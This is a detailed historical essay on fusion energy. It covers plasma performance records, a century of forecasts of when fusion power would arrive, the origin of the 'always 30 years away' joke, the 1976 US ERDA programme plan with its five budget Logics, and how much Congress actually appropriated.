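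The choice also determines which machine holds the record. Manheimer gives it to JT-60, at 1.6 × 10²¹, and ITER also ranks JT-60 first. Wurzel and Hsu's highest value for JT-60 is 5.6 × 10²⁰, about a third of Manheimer's figure and well below their value for TFTR. The hottest JT-60U plasma they list, from 1996, had nuclei at 45 keV and a density of 4.35 × 10¹⁹. It would need a confinement time of 0.8 seconds to reach 1.6 × 10²¹, but they list 0.26 seconds. If the plasma was heating up quickly, that could account for most of the difference.

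### Other measures of progress

Measured by fusion gain, tokamaks kept improving for longer, and JET, not TFTR, holds the record. JET's gain rose fivefold between its first tritium pulses in 1991 and pulse 42976 in 1997. On Wurzel and Hsu's definition, the 1997 plasma had a triple product 40 per cent lower than that of TFTR's record plasma but about four times the gain, partly because TFTR's nuclei were hotter than is useful. A chart of gain can only include machines that used tritium, so it has no magnetic results from before 1991 and cannot replace a chart of the triple product. Records for fusion energy per pulse continued until 2023.

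*Unveiling the steady progress toward fusion energy gain* (2021), the American Physical Society's summary of Wurzel and Hsu's work, describes rapid progress from the 1960s to the 1990s, then slower growth, then a sharp rise at the National Ignition Facility, a laser experiment. In 2017 that facility reached a triple product of 1.7 × 10²², more than 20 times TFTR's, but its gain was 0.03. Wurzel and Hsu warn that laser and magnetic machines are hard to compare. The laser figures depend on favourable assumptions, such as uniform pressure in the fuel. The fuel also absorbs less than a fiftieth of the laser energy, while a magnetically confined plasma absorbs most of its heating.

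Once the laser-driven fuel began to heat itself strongly, the triple product stopped being a useful measure of performance. In 2021 the gain rose to 0.69 but the triple product fell slightly, because burning fuel flies apart sooner. The gain first exceeded 1 in December 2022, when a shot released 3.1 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.0 megajoules of laser light. The record gain of 4.13 was set in April 2025, with 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.1 megajoules of laser light.

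An early forecast for laser fusion also proved far too hopeful. John Nuckolls, who proposed the method at Livermore in the early 1960s, expected it to take about 1,000 joules of laser energy. The shot that first passed breakeven took 2,000 times as much. Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, recalled Nuckolls's estimate in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) and attributed it to the simple, one-dimensional models of the time.

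## What was predicted about fusion power, and when it was supposed to arrive

Nuckolls wrongly predicted how much laser energy fusion would take. Most public forecasters of fusion power instead predicted how many years away it was, which is the horizon of the forecast. The year of the forecast plus the horizon gives the implied arrival date. "Twenty years away" meant 1975 in 1955 and 2041 in 2021, so the arrival date can move later even if the horizon stays the same or shrinks. As of December 2026 no fusion plant supplies electricity, so everyone who expected one by now was too optimistic.

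### Twenty years, in 1955 and 1958

Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over the first Geneva conference on atomic energy, made the best-known early forecast there in August 1955. In remarks reprinted in IAEA (2008), an anniversary booklet from the International Atomic Energy Agency, he predicted that within two decades scientists would find a way to control the release of fusion energy, and that this would solve the world's energy problem forever. He called the technical problems formidable but pointed out that Enrico Fermi had started the first fission reactor less than fifteen years earlier. Time's *The Atomic Future* reported that he expected useful electricity from fusion by 1975 and considered this estimate conservative. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, replied that fusion was a long-range project and that uranium would remain the standard fuel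 for some time, barring an unforeseen breakthrough.

According to the physicist Dennis Whyte in Inside Science's *Fusion in the Early Years* (2017), researchers in the 1950s thought fusion would develop as quickly as fission had and might be only about five years away. But fusion had no equivalent of Fermi's self-sustaining reactor to start from.

The opening speaker at the 2008 IAEA fusion conference defended Bhabha's forecast as true "in some sense", because within twenty years tokamaks had confined plasma at 1 keV and produced neutrons. That is generous, since Bhabha had been talking about electricity, and in 1974 the French tokamak TFR still had a triple product about 360 times too low for breakeven. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems tells a story in which reporters at the next conference asked Bhabha how much longer fusion would take, and he answered, "Twenty minus two." Few later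 forecasters reduced their estimates to account for the years that had passed.

By that second conference, in September 1958, the ZETA neutrons had embarrassed the British, and several speakers were more cautious. Peter Thonemann thought physicists would need ten years to learn whether fusion could generate electricity and another ten to learn whether it was economical. Cockcroft agreed. Edward Teller thought fusion could be made to work but doubted it would have practical importance in the twentieth century, partly because radiation would damage the reactor's materials and make the energy expensive. The foreword to the IAEA booklet wrongly credits him with predicting fusion energy before the century's end. Artsimovich gave no date. He compared the state of the research to Purgatory and said nobody knew how long physicists would have to stay there.

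Eduard Hintz, a German plasma physicist who attended as a young researcher, explained in the same booklet where the usual number came from. Journalists would not accept "we don't know", so scientists said "20 years or more", because nobody could foresee what would happen over that long. He later thought it might have been a mistake to give numbers at all. Lawson recalled in 2005 that most people had been talking about twenty years or so, but he knew he would not see fusion power in his lifetime. Modern Power Systems also cites a nuclear spokesman of the time who gave twenty years as the normal period for bringing any new technology into use. He was talking about the fast breeder reactor, which also failed to arrive on time.

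Some early forecasts were based on a plan. Spitzer, for example, allowed about a decade for three machines before a power plant. But many people who said "twenty years" seem to have meant that fusion power was too far off to predict.

### Forecasts from 1968 to the 2010s

In February 1968 *Science News* ran a short item headed "Power within 30 years", which *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* (Temming) reprints. David Rose, a fusion researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought full-scale development could begin within five years. He expected fusion to take another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid, or 25 to 35 years in all. Rose made this forecast six months before Artsimovich announced the T-3 results at Novosibirsk, and even T-3's triple product turned out to be 23,500 times too small for breakeven.

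Richard Post of Livermore had better evidence and was more optimistic when he published *Fusion: The Uncertain Certainty* in October 1971. T-3 had come within about a factor of three of the confinement time that collisions alone would allow, and Livermore's own mirror machine, 2X, had held a plasma at nearly 100 million degrees. Post argued that a ring-shaped machine could make up for some extra leakage by being larger, because confinement time grows as the square of the machine's size. He expected the first applications of fusion power in the 1980s and thought its economic and environmental side could be fully under way by 1990.

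Post's forecast depended on research budgets growing and on the next five years of confinement experiments going well. He also admitted that no decisive experiment had yet proved fusion feasible. Budgets did grow at first. Conn (1999), in *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future*, reports that American spending on magnetic fusion rose from about 30 million dollars a year in 1970 to over 300 million by 1980, though part of the increase was inflation. Lack of money therefore cannot explain why nothing resembling a power plant was in sight by 1980. Post had expected turbulence to be the last obstacle, and it became a bigger one when experimenters began heating tokamaks strongly.

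In 1972, Artsimovich avoided giving a date by saying that fusion "will be ready when society needs it" (quoted in Fumento, 2017, *State of the Union*). Demand for forecast dates grew after the 1973 oil crisis. Conn, who worked on fusion at the time, remembers researchers being asked, "What can you deliver, and on what timetable?" Dates became part of requests for funds, and the official American plan of 1976 proposed a demonstration plant by about 2000 if Congress paid for it.

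The table below lists forecasts whose wording survives. The 1980 forecast comes from the Christian Science Monitor's *US scientists see 'takeoff' for fusion power in 10 years*, and Lockheed Martin's comes from *Forever 20 years away* (Brooks, 2014). *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) quotes the other forecasts from 1989 onwards, except the one by Dale Meade, who had led the American team that designed a proposed ignition experiment. His forecast is in the IAEA booklet.

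| Forecaster | Year | Event predicted | Horizon (years) | Implied arrival date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homi Bhabha | 1955 | Controlled fusion and useful electricity | 20 | 1975 | Missed |
| Peter Thonemann | 1958 | Knowing whether fusion can generate electricity | 10 | 1968 | Missed |
| Peter Thonemann | 1958 | Knowing whether it is economic | 20 | 1978 | Missed |
| Edward Teller | 1958 | No practical importance before 2000 | Over 40 | After 2000 | Correct |
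| David Rose | 1968 | Start of full-scale development | 5 | 1973 | Missed; only experiments under design |
| David Rose | 1968 | Power on the grid | 25–35 | 1993–2003 | Missed |
| Richard Post | 1971 | First applications | 9–18 | 1980s | Missed |
| US researchers | 1980 | Ignition in the laboratory | About 5 | Mid-1980s | Missed |
| Committee led by John Holdren | 1989 | Large-scale commercial use | At least 26, probably 41 or more | After 2015, probably after 2030 | Correct so far |
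| Colombo and Farinelli | 1992 | Commercial fusion | 40–50 | 2032–2042 | Open |
| McCracken and Stott | 2005 | Power on the grid | Up to 30 | By 2035 | Open |
| Dale Meade | 2008 | Proof that fusion energy is feasible | 17 | 2025 | Missed; no magnetic machine past breakeven |
| McCracken and Stott | 2012 | Power on the grid | Up to 30 | By 2042 | Open |
| European fusion roadmap | 2012 | Fusion electricity | 38 | 2050 | Open |
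| Lockheed Martin | 2014 | Truck-sized reactor able to power a city | 10 | 2024 | Missed |
| H. Hornfeld | 2016 | Commercial fusion electricity | 10 | 2026 | Missed |

Only two forecasts have come true so far, Teller's and that of Holdren's committee, and both said that fusion would not arrive before a certain date. Such forecasts are safer, because delays cannot prove them wrong. Teller's was still a real judgement, because he made it when Thonemann and Cockcroft expected to have answers within twenty years, and the problem he gave as his reason still worries engineers.

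Bhabha's 1955 forecast implied that fusion electricity would arrive in 1975, while forecasts from 2012 implied a date between 2042 and 2050. The expected date had therefore receded by 67 to 75 years in 57 years. It also receded between the 2005 and 2012 editions of McCracken and Stott's book, which both put electricity on the grid "within 30 years".

### How the joke began

Nobody seems to know who first said that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* looked for the origin without finding it. The oldest trace it found was one researcher's recollection that fusion was 50 years away in the 1960s, which is weak evidence of what people said at the time. In 1986 J. Sheffield of Oak Ridge told a conference panel that commercial fusion "always seems to be 25 or 30 years away", a similar complaint without the claim that it always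 will be.

The familiar wording appeared in print by 1990. *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, a web page that traces sayings to their first printed uses, cites a *Business Week* article in which the physicist Robert Park of the University of Maryland said that people had long been saying it, "Except now, it seems to be 60 years away." A year later *U.S. News & World Report* printed the version that calls fusion the energy source of the future and says it always will be. The pattern comes from an older joke that Brazil is the country of the future and always will be.

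The number in the joke has varied. In the texts that Takeda and colleagues collected, it is 50 years in all five versions from 1996 to 2011 and 30 in all four from 2018 onwards. Steve Cowley, who headed the UK Atomic Energy Authority, was already using 30 in 2010. Others say 10, 20 or 40. Real forecasters also used all of these numbers, so the joke's exaggeration is mainly in the word "always".

### What 45 texts add up to

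To test the joke, Takeda and colleagues searched three databases of academic literature for texts about fusion containing phrases such as "years away" and "always years". They read the candidates in full and followed up their references. They accepted reports, government documents and editorials as well as journal articles. The collection covers 1985 to 2022 and contains 45 texts, the earliest from 1986.

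They took from each text the number of years until a demonstration plant (the first to send electricity to the grid) or the first commercial plant. They used the midpoint of any range, and judged from context when a text did not specify the type of plant. Some texts mention both types, and the collection has 23 figures for a demonstration plant and 26 for a commercial one.

They then fitted a straight line and a curve to each group. The curve for demonstration plants gives the horizons below, which Takeda and colleagues describe as the values for now and for 10, 20 and 30 years ago. Refitting their data shows that "now" means 2022, the year of the latest texts. Counting from 2023, when the paper appeared, would make each arrival date a year later.

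| Year | Fitted horizon (years) | Implied arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

Takeda and colleagues call the joke that fusion is always 30 years away "proven wrong, technically speaking". They are right that the forecast was not always 30 years. But the joke is about fusion never getting closer, and over these thirty years the predicted wait shrank by only 1.5 years, while the implied arrival date slipped by 28 or 29. A reader who believed the 1992 figure would have expected a plant in 2011.

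The straight lines give a similar result. The horizon shrinks by 0.25 years per year for a demonstration plant and by 0.43 for a commercial one. It would have to shrink by a full year each year for fusion to be on schedule, so the predicted date recedes by nine months every year for a demonstration plant and by about seven for a commercial one. A contributor to an online forum joked in 2006 that fusion had been 40 years away thirty years earlier and was now only 25 years away, so it would be "about a fortnight" away by the end of the 23rd century.

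If the lines continued, the horizon would reach zero in about 2105 for the first demonstration plant and 2100 for the first commercial one. A commercial plant cannot come before the first demonstration plant, which is a good reason not to extend the lines. One sentence of the paper swaps the slopes for the two kinds of plant. The table of results has them right, and a fresh fit to the 23 demonstration figures confirms it.

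Neither line is statistically significant, because scatter alone would produce slopes this steep about one time in five or six. The curves fit better, and chance would rarely produce them. But only one of the 23 demonstration figures is from before 2000, a 1989 remark that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away". The curve's value of 19.3 years for 1992 depends on that remark and on the shape set by later texts.

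A more basic problem is what Takeda and colleagues counted as a forecast. They acknowledge that their search was not systematic and that many of the statements are opinions, not assessments. They also assumed that anyone who quotes a number agrees with it. A search for "always years" finds the joke that fusion is always some number of years away, and at least 13 of the 45 texts repeat it or something like it. One is a 2018 chapter that Takeda co-wrote, which mentions the "longstanding quip". Another is a book by F. F. Chen that aims to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away, but Takeda and colleagues record it as a forecast of 50 years.

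In *Examination of the United States domestic fusion program*, an undergraduate thesis that compares past forecasts with what happened, Merriman (2015) wrote that fusion had been "forty years away" since the 1950s. The thesis is counted as a forecast of 40 years from 2015. Dean's history of the American programme is counted as a forecast of a demonstration plant in 20 years, but the 2025 date he mentions was a target that a government panel recommended around 1990, and he was explaining that the money for it never came. Another text gives 2035 as the earliest date for a burning plasma experiment, not a power plant.

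These errors do not all bias the result in the same direction. The commercial figures include 11 of the 13 versions of the joke. Without them, the commercial horizon shrinks slightly faster, by about 0.6 years per year, so the jokes did not cause the decline. The predicted date still moves later, and the trend is still not significant.

The best evidence for Takeda and colleagues' view comes from 2012 to 2022, when the fitted horizon fell by ten years, so the implied date stayed at 2040. That had not happened in either of the two previous decades. However, 11 of the 23 demonstration figures date from 2020 to 2022, and six of those repeat targets set by governments, ITER or private companies, which are statements of intent. Whether these targets hold will become clear only as 2040 approaches, and the 18-year horizon is about as long as the one that failed in 1992.

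### Turchi's rule

Peter Turchi, a plasma physicist with sixty years in the field, proposed a different rule in *Fusion power's future*, a letter to *Physics Today* (Turchi, 2022). He wrote that the reactor was 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20 years old, and so on. Under this rule, every year the wait grows by one year and the predicted date moves two years later.

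The rule works for only part of the record. The programme's age below counts from 1951, when American funding began.

- In 1955 the programme was 4 years old, but Bhabha's horizon was 20 years. In 1968 it was 17, and Rose's horizon for the grid was 25 to 35.
- In 1971 the programme was 20, and Post expected fusion to be in full swing in 19 years. In 1992 it was 41, and Colombo and Farinelli put commercial fusion 40 or 50 years away.
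- The curve that Takeda and colleagues fitted for commercial plants peaked at 53 years in 2001, when the programme was 50.
- In 2012 the programme was 61, but McCracken and Stott's horizon was 30 years and the European roadmap's was 38.

Turchi's rule therefore describes the period from about 1970 to 2000 well. During that time, researchers learned how much heat a plasma loses and how large a machine they would need. Before that period forecasters were more cautious than the rule, and after it they were more hopeful. Turchi wrote that a commercially viable reactor could be more than 50 years away, a lower figure than the rule gives for 2022. The rule summarises the briefings he had heard, which may have differed from what people published.

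Turchi argues that while a technology is still in its exploratory stage, enthusiasm can drive forecasts more than facts do. People used to joke that electric rocket propulsion, like fusion, was always thirty years away, and hundreds of spacecraft now use it. Its engineers could build and test new versions often and quickly, but fusion machines may be too large and expensive for that. Turchi, who works for a small fusion company, sees some hope in smaller, cheaper designs. The rocket example also shows that decades of missed dates do not prove that a technology will never work.

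Recent forecasts about artificial intelligence have mostly been too slow, whereas fusion forecasts were too optimistic. Some people have argued that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) must be at least as far off as commercial fusion, because fusion has well-understood physics, an agreed design and billions in funding, and general AI had none of these. This reasoning depends on the better-understood technology arriving first. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found most of them too slow. The public and the forecasters with the best records in geopolitics were furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve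 a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. The two records are not directly comparable, because Todd's forecasts covered months or a few years and mostly concerned test scores and revenue, while fusion forecasters tried to date a working industry decades ahead. But the AI record shows that experts are not always too optimistic about new technology. AI developers can train and test a new model within months, while fusion researchers have waited decades for the next machine, a difference that fits Turchi's explanation. The missed fusion dates are a reason to distrust new fusion dates, but they are little help in predicting how long other technologies will take.

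## The 1976 United States plan, its dates for each budget, and what was spent

Most forecasts of fusion power gave a date but no budget. In July 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which ran American fusion research from 1975 to 1977, published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*, with a budget for each date. The plan projected that a demonstration plant could run in about 1990 under the largest budget and in 2005 under the smallest one that led to a plant. Each date depended on its budget, so a missed date counts against the forecast only if Congress provided the money. By 1998 it had provided less than a third of what the plan required for a plant in that year.

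### Five budgets

Robert Hirsch, who then headed the fusion programme, started the planning in December 1975, and Stephen Dean chaired the committee. The planners thought that others would decide how badly the country needed fusion and how much to spend on it, so they drew up five programmes, called Logics, and left the choice to the government and Congress. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and cover the years from 1978 until the plant starts.

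| Logic | Average per year (million dollars) | Highest year (million dollars) | Total (billion dollars) | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: level-of-effort research | No yearly table | No yearly table | No total | None |
| II: moderately expanding | 580 | 855 (2000) | 16.2 | 2005 |
| III: aggressive | 740 | 1,041 (1995) | 15.5 | 1998 |
| IV: accelerated | 920 | 1,329 (1990) | 14.8 | 1993 |
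| V: maximum effective effort | 1,550 | 2,196 (1983) | 20.1 | 1990 |

Under Logic I, the government would support research at some arbitrary level to build basic understanding. Under Logic II, new projects would wait until older ones freed up money. Under Logic III, a project would start once the science justified it, and under Logic IV, as soon as planners had defined the need for it. Under Logic V, the government would grant all reasonable requests immediately and rush construction.

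In these figures, the slower Logic II costs 1.5 billion dollars more than Logic IV, mainly because the laboratories operate for 28 years instead of 16. Logic V costs the most because it funds more machines at once. For example, it spends 4.9 billion dollars on building alternatives to the tokamak, compared with 2 billion in Logics III and IV.

### The machines in order

ERDA expected the first demonstration plant to be a tokamak, built after three earlier machines. The costs below are for construction only, and the dates run from the start of each project to its completion.

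| Machine | Purpose | Cost (million dollars) | Logic III | Logic II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFTR | First large D-T experiment | 228 | Ready in 1981 | Ready in 1981 |
| Prototype power reactor or ignition test reactor | Reactor-like or ignited plasma | 400 | 1979–1985 | 1984–1989 |
| Experimental power reactor | Reliable net electricity | 800 | 1985–1991 | 1991–1997 |
| Demonstration plant | Model for commercial plants | 1,200 | 1991–1998 | 1998–2005 |

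The four machines accounted for only about a sixth of the cost of Logic III. Most of the rest would have paid for running laboratories and experiments. The plan also included a reactor for testing materials and engineering, and work on mirror machines and other designs in case the tokamak failed. A mirror machine could have led to a demonstration plant in about 2004, and the other designs in about 2007.

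The schedule left little time to learn from one machine before starting the next. Under Logic III, the government would choose the successor to TFTR in 1979, two years before TFTR was due to run. Work on the demonstration plant would begin in the year the experimental power reactor was finished.

### What the planners assumed about physics

ERDA's dates also depended on physics. In 1979 the planners would rate the tokamak's physics and engineering as good, fair or poor and choose the next machine accordingly. They would assess mirror machines in 1982 and the other designs in 1985.

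With Logic III funding, the plant was expected to start running in 1998. If the tokamak assessment went better than expected, the programme could skip a step and have a plant by 1995. If it went worse, the programme would need another large experiment in ordinary hydrogen, and the plant would not run until 2005. If all the ratings were poor, there would be a new review in 1982 and no date for the plant. Even a decision in 1979 to wait for more information could delay the plant to 2004. The date could therefore vary by ten years at one level of funding, depending on the physics results, compared with a fifteen-year difference between Logics II and V.

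The planners acknowledged how far they had to extrapolate. Tokamaks in 1976 typically heated nuclei to between 0.5 and 1.5 keV, while a reactor needed about 10 keV. Experimenters were injecting neutral beams of about 0.3 megawatts, and a reactor might need 100 megawatts. Theory predicted that heat would leak in a significantly different way once electrons passed 1 or 2 keV, but PLT, the machine meant to test this, had been running for only a few months.

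ERDA also refused to say which programme was most likely to succeed. A faster pace meant committing money before earlier results were known, but a larger budget paid for more parallel work, and the planners could not calculate the net effect on the chance of success. They called the plan a management tool and warned against following it "blindly to the end goal".

The planners had worked out only Logic III in detail. Fusion Power Associates' *Magnetic Confinement Fusion Program Plan Posted* (2021) lists the plan's four volumes, a summary followed by three on Logic III. The dates for the other programmes are rougher estimates.

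### What Congress paid

Richard Rowberg of the Congressional Research Service gives the appropriation for every year to 2000 in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (2000). He reports that in 1976 the administration chose a slower pace than Logic III. ERDA told the congressional committee on atomic energy that a demonstration plant could not be ready before 2005 to 2010. The committee called the delay unacceptable and added money. Spending nearly doubled, from $157 million in fiscal 1976 to $312 million in fiscal 1977, which began in October 1976.

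The next table compares appropriations with three of the plan's budgets, using Rowberg's allowance for inflation. Other accounts differ by a few per cent. Potter, for example, gives 316 million dollars for 1977 and 468.5 million for 1984, and Dean gives 365 million for 1995 and 225 million for 1997.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation (million dollars of the time) | Appropriation (million 1978 dollars) | Logic II | Logic III | Logic V |
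|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 325 | 325 | 303 | 410 | 650 |
| 1980 | 355 | 297 | 329 | 528 | 1,627 |
| 1984 | 471 | 303 | 413 | 648 | 1,829 |
| 1990 | 331 | 173 | 613 | 746 | 985 |
| 1995 | 373 | 168 | 600 | 1,041 | Plant running |
| 1996 | 244 | 108 | 571 | 852 | Plant running |
| 1997 | 233 | 101 | 582 | 703 | Plant running |

The highest appropriation was in 1984, but adjusted for inflation, spending peaked in 1977 at about $334 million in 1978 dollars. It then stayed almost flat until 1984, although all four programmes that led to a plant required it to grow.

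US appropriations in 1978 and 1979 were slightly above ERDA's Logic II budget, under which the plan projected a plant in 2005. They fell below that budget in 1980, and by 1990 they were little more than a quarter of it.

From 1978 to 1998, the year a plant was due under Logic III, Congress provided about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars. Logic III required $15.5 billion. Logic II would have required about $11 billion by 1998, with its plant due in 2005.

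### The Act of 1980

Congress adopted a date for fusion power as spending was falling behind the 1976 plan. In September 1979 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, published *Fusion: A Possible Option for Solving Long-Term Energy Problems*. Officials at the Department of Energy, which had absorbed ERDA, told the auditors that commercial reactors could supply significant amounts of energy between 2025 and 2050, after about 18 billion dollars of development. The auditors warned that earlier predictions had been too optimistic, and asked the department to describe fusion in its budget requests as a long-term option whose commercial potential was unknown.

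In December a House committee discussed the department's estimates for a first demonstration plant. A plant in 1995 would cost $12.1 billion in 1981 dollars, with annual budgets of over $1 billion. A plant in 2000 would cost $11.9 billion, with annual budgets peaking at $700 million. These estimates were consistent with the auditors' dates, because a first plant would come long before fusion supplied much of the country's electricity.

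President Carter signed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act on 7 October 1980. The act set goals of an engineering test device by 1990 and a demonstration plant by 2000. Dean describes it as a 20-year, $20 billion effort that Congress approved overwhelmingly.

The Act authorised this spending, but Congress provides the money through separate appropriation laws each year, and these never followed the Act's schedule. Appropriations from 1981 to 2000 came to 6.8 billion dollars, about a third of the planned sum even before allowing for inflation.

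Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981 and declared the energy crisis over. His administration thought the government should pay for basic research and leave the development of new energy technology to companies. Its first budget requested 460 million dollars for fusion, up from 396 million the year before, and 242 million for renewable energy, down from 654 million. Fusion could count as basic research, and its budget held until 1984.

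The case for a rapid programme had weakened by then. Potter notes that oil prices fell by almost 70 per cent in real terms between 1981 and 1986. In 1984 the House appropriations committee was concerned that the department now put practical fusion power 40 to 50 years away, and it proposed cutting 64 million dollars from the next year's request. The administration reduced its requests from 483 million dollars for 1985 to 333 million for 1987. Rowberg thinks the prospect of paying for another four or five decades was a major reason Congress later turned the programme towards science.

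The department's plans also changed. Its Office of Energy Research (1985) described fusion as a "future energy option" and promised cost-effective progress. The Energy Research Advisory Board (ERAB, 1986) pointed out that the department's plan did not explicitly extend to a prototype plant, although one would probably be needed before commercial use.

### The target of 2025 and the cancelled machines

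In 1990 a committee under H. Guyford Stever, a former presidential science adviser, recommended a new date for the demonstration plant, 2025. Within ten years the official goal had moved back by 25 years, from 20 years away to 35. This forecast was also conditional on the budget rising from 318 million dollars in 1990 to 620 million in 1996, and on a machine called the Compact Ignition Tokamak being built in the early 1990s. The department kept the target until 1995. In 1996 Congress provided 244 million, about 40 per cent of the assumed amount.

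The Compact Ignition Tokamak was one of several large projects that the United States abandoned:

- The Mirror Fusion Test Facility at Livermore was the largest American alternative to the tokamak. According to Potter, the department mothballed it the day after workers finished building it and cancelled it in 1986, before it had run a single experiment.
- The Compact Ignition Tokamak was to follow TFTR and reach ignition. In 1988 Congress refused construction money because of budget constraints, and the department cancelled the project in 1990.
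- The Burning Plasma Experiment was a smaller and cheaper replacement. The department cancelled it in 1991.
- The Tokamak Physics Experiment, smaller still, was to hold a plasma in a steady state and supplement ITER. Congress allowed preliminary work in 1992. A year later a Senate committee worried that the investment would be lost if other countries did not commit themselves to ITER, and the project ended with the budget cut of 1996.

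Three of these were attempts to build a successor to TFTR, each less ambitious than the one before. TFTR closed in April 1997, and Dean writes that Congress ordered the closure. In September 1997 a panel of presidential advisers blamed the low budget for both the early shutdown and the loss of the Tokamak Physics Experiment.

The budget cut of 1996 was the sharpest in the programme's history. Rowberg's text puts it at 40 per cent, but his table shows a cut of 34 per cent from the year before, to 33 per cent below the request. Congress wanted to reduce overall federal spending. Dean adds that it had grown impatient because the ITER partners, who had been designing that machine since the late 1980s, could not agree to build it. Congress told the department to expect flat budgets and to concentrate on plasma science and alternatives to the tokamak. The programme's restructured plan contained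 no date for a demonstration plant. In 1998 the United States left ITER, and fusion moved from the government's energy account to its science account.

### The "fusion never" chart

Most people who know of the 1976 plan know it from a chart. Dean's 2004 history included a version that plotted actual budgets against Logic III in 1978 dollars. The famous version appeared in April 2012 in *MIT Fusion Researchers Answer Your Questions*, in which six researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology replied to readers of the technology website Slashdot. They redrew ERDA's four paths to a reactor in 2012 dollars and added a fifth line for business as usual, which would never lead to a reactor. A black line shows what the United States actually spent, which soon drops below all five.

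The researchers had an immediate reason to publish it, since the government was proposing to close Alcator C-Mod, the tokamak they all worked on. They asked readers to write to Congress. They argued that the time needed to reach fusion power depended on spending, and that the remaining 80 billion dollars or so would take about 40 years at the rate the world was then spending. They also wrote that the only overly optimistic predictions were a few from the 1950s, but Post's forecast of 1971 and the ignition forecast of 1980 also failed.

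The lowest line on the chart became known as "fusion never". In a *New Yorker* article quoted by Steger (2021), Steven Cowley described American spending as close to "the maximum amount you could spend in order to never get there". In *What's the deal with fusion power?*, the blogger klotza (2016) compared the chart with its source, called it accurate and concluded, "Their prediction was correct."

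The chart represents the budgets fairly but departs from the 1976 plan. ERDA wrote that a practical system "might never be built" if Logic I continued, which was a warning, not a prediction. It also did not claim that the other budgets would be sufficient whatever the experiments showed. The chart gives each path one date and leaves out the optimistic and pessimistic cases, so it does not show that Logic III could have led to a plant in 1995, in 2005 or not at all. The absence of a plant fits ERDA's warning, but it would also be the result if fusion were harder than the planners thought. Spending never followed the higher lines long enough to test them.

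The black line also covers only American spending. ERDA estimated that the United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort in 1976, and JET was a European project. A reader who takes the line for worldwide spending will underestimate the total effort.

*The New Yorker* overstated the annual cost of Logic V, the fastest programme, putting it at around nine billion dollars in today's money. Consumer prices were about four times as high in 2021 as in 1978, so that figure matches the programme's most expensive year, 1983. The average over its thirteen years would have been a little over six billion.

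## Whether more money would have brought fusion power sooner

Many fusion researchers think fusion power is late because governments never paid enough for it. Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, writes in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that for much of its history fusion received money "at a sub-critical level". He argues that the American programme stagnated for twenty years because nobody invested enough to solve all the problems.

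Under Logic III of the 1976 plan, 15.5 billion dollars in 1978 money would have bought a demonstration plant in 1998. That is true only if ERDA's dates were realistic for its budgets and money was the only obstacle. Congress did not provide the budgets, so it is hard to judge whether the plan would have worked with them. The evidence has to come from the machines that did get their money and from programmes outside the United States.

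### What an unpaid budget can prove

ERDA's forecast dates assumed budgets that Congress did not provide. The lack of a fusion plant by those dates is therefore not evidence that the forecasts were right or wrong. People who cite the "fusion never" chart often wrongly infer from the missing funding that the forecasts were right.

Conn offers the best defence of the funding argument. He argues that every large rise or fall in American fusion spending followed an event outside the laboratories. The oil shock of 1973 brought the growth of the 1970s, and cheap oil and a new president ended it. The ITER project grew out of the 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev in Geneva. Scientific results brought only small increases and perhaps prevented deeper cuts. The dates support his view that the cuts did not reflect poor scientific results, because appropriations fell by nearly a third between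 1984 and 1990, while TFTR and JET were setting records.

His strongest example is laser fusion. From the mid-1980s its researchers asked for a laser powerful enough to ignite a pellet of fuel, but defence officials resisted. After President Bush halted underground nuclear tests in 1992, the weapons laboratories needed another way to study nuclear weapons, and the government approved the National Ignition Facility at a cost of more than a billion dollars. The laser could not have passed breakeven without that money, but the funding did not make it possible to predict when it would. In 1999 Conn expected the facility to start work between 2006 and 2008. It started in 2009, and its researchers then needed thirteen years to pass breakeven.

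A critical essay in the review Inference uses Conn's history to argue against fusion. If spending rose and fell with the price of oil, the reason may be that nobody ever established a need for fusion: "If necessity is the mother of invention, controlled fusion is an orphan." This argument concerns whether more money would have been well spent, and leaves open whether it would have brought fusion power sooner.

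### The machine that Congress did pay for

Congress paid for TFTR, the first machine in ERDA's sequence. It still did not reach breakeven, mainly because strongly heated plasmas lost energy faster than its designers had expected.

A defender of the funding argument can reply that TFTR was the cheap option. According to Conn, the Atomic Energy Commission said at a meeting in the last week of 1974 that the next large machine must cost no more than 100 million dollars. Oak Ridge had studied a superconducting tokamak meant to ignite, but it would have cost far more. Princeton proposed to reach breakeven with less confinement by having fast nuclei from the beams produce much of the fusion. TFTR eventually cost more than 300 million dollars, although the dollar lost about half its value between 1977 and 1982.

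With more money the United States might have built the Oak Ridge machine, but it would probably have missed its target too. Conn recalls that the design went far beyond what existing experiments had shown, and its designers had no better data on strongly heated plasmas than Princeton's did. TFTR's record plasma held its energy for only about a third as long as the confinement law of the 1970s gives. A tokamak would have to be about 1.8 times larger in every dimension, with nearly six times the volume, to make up that difference at the same density, temperature and magnetic field, according to Goldston's later formula. The D-shaped plasmas of later machines would have recovered part of the loss, but nobody could have known in 1974 how much to allow for.

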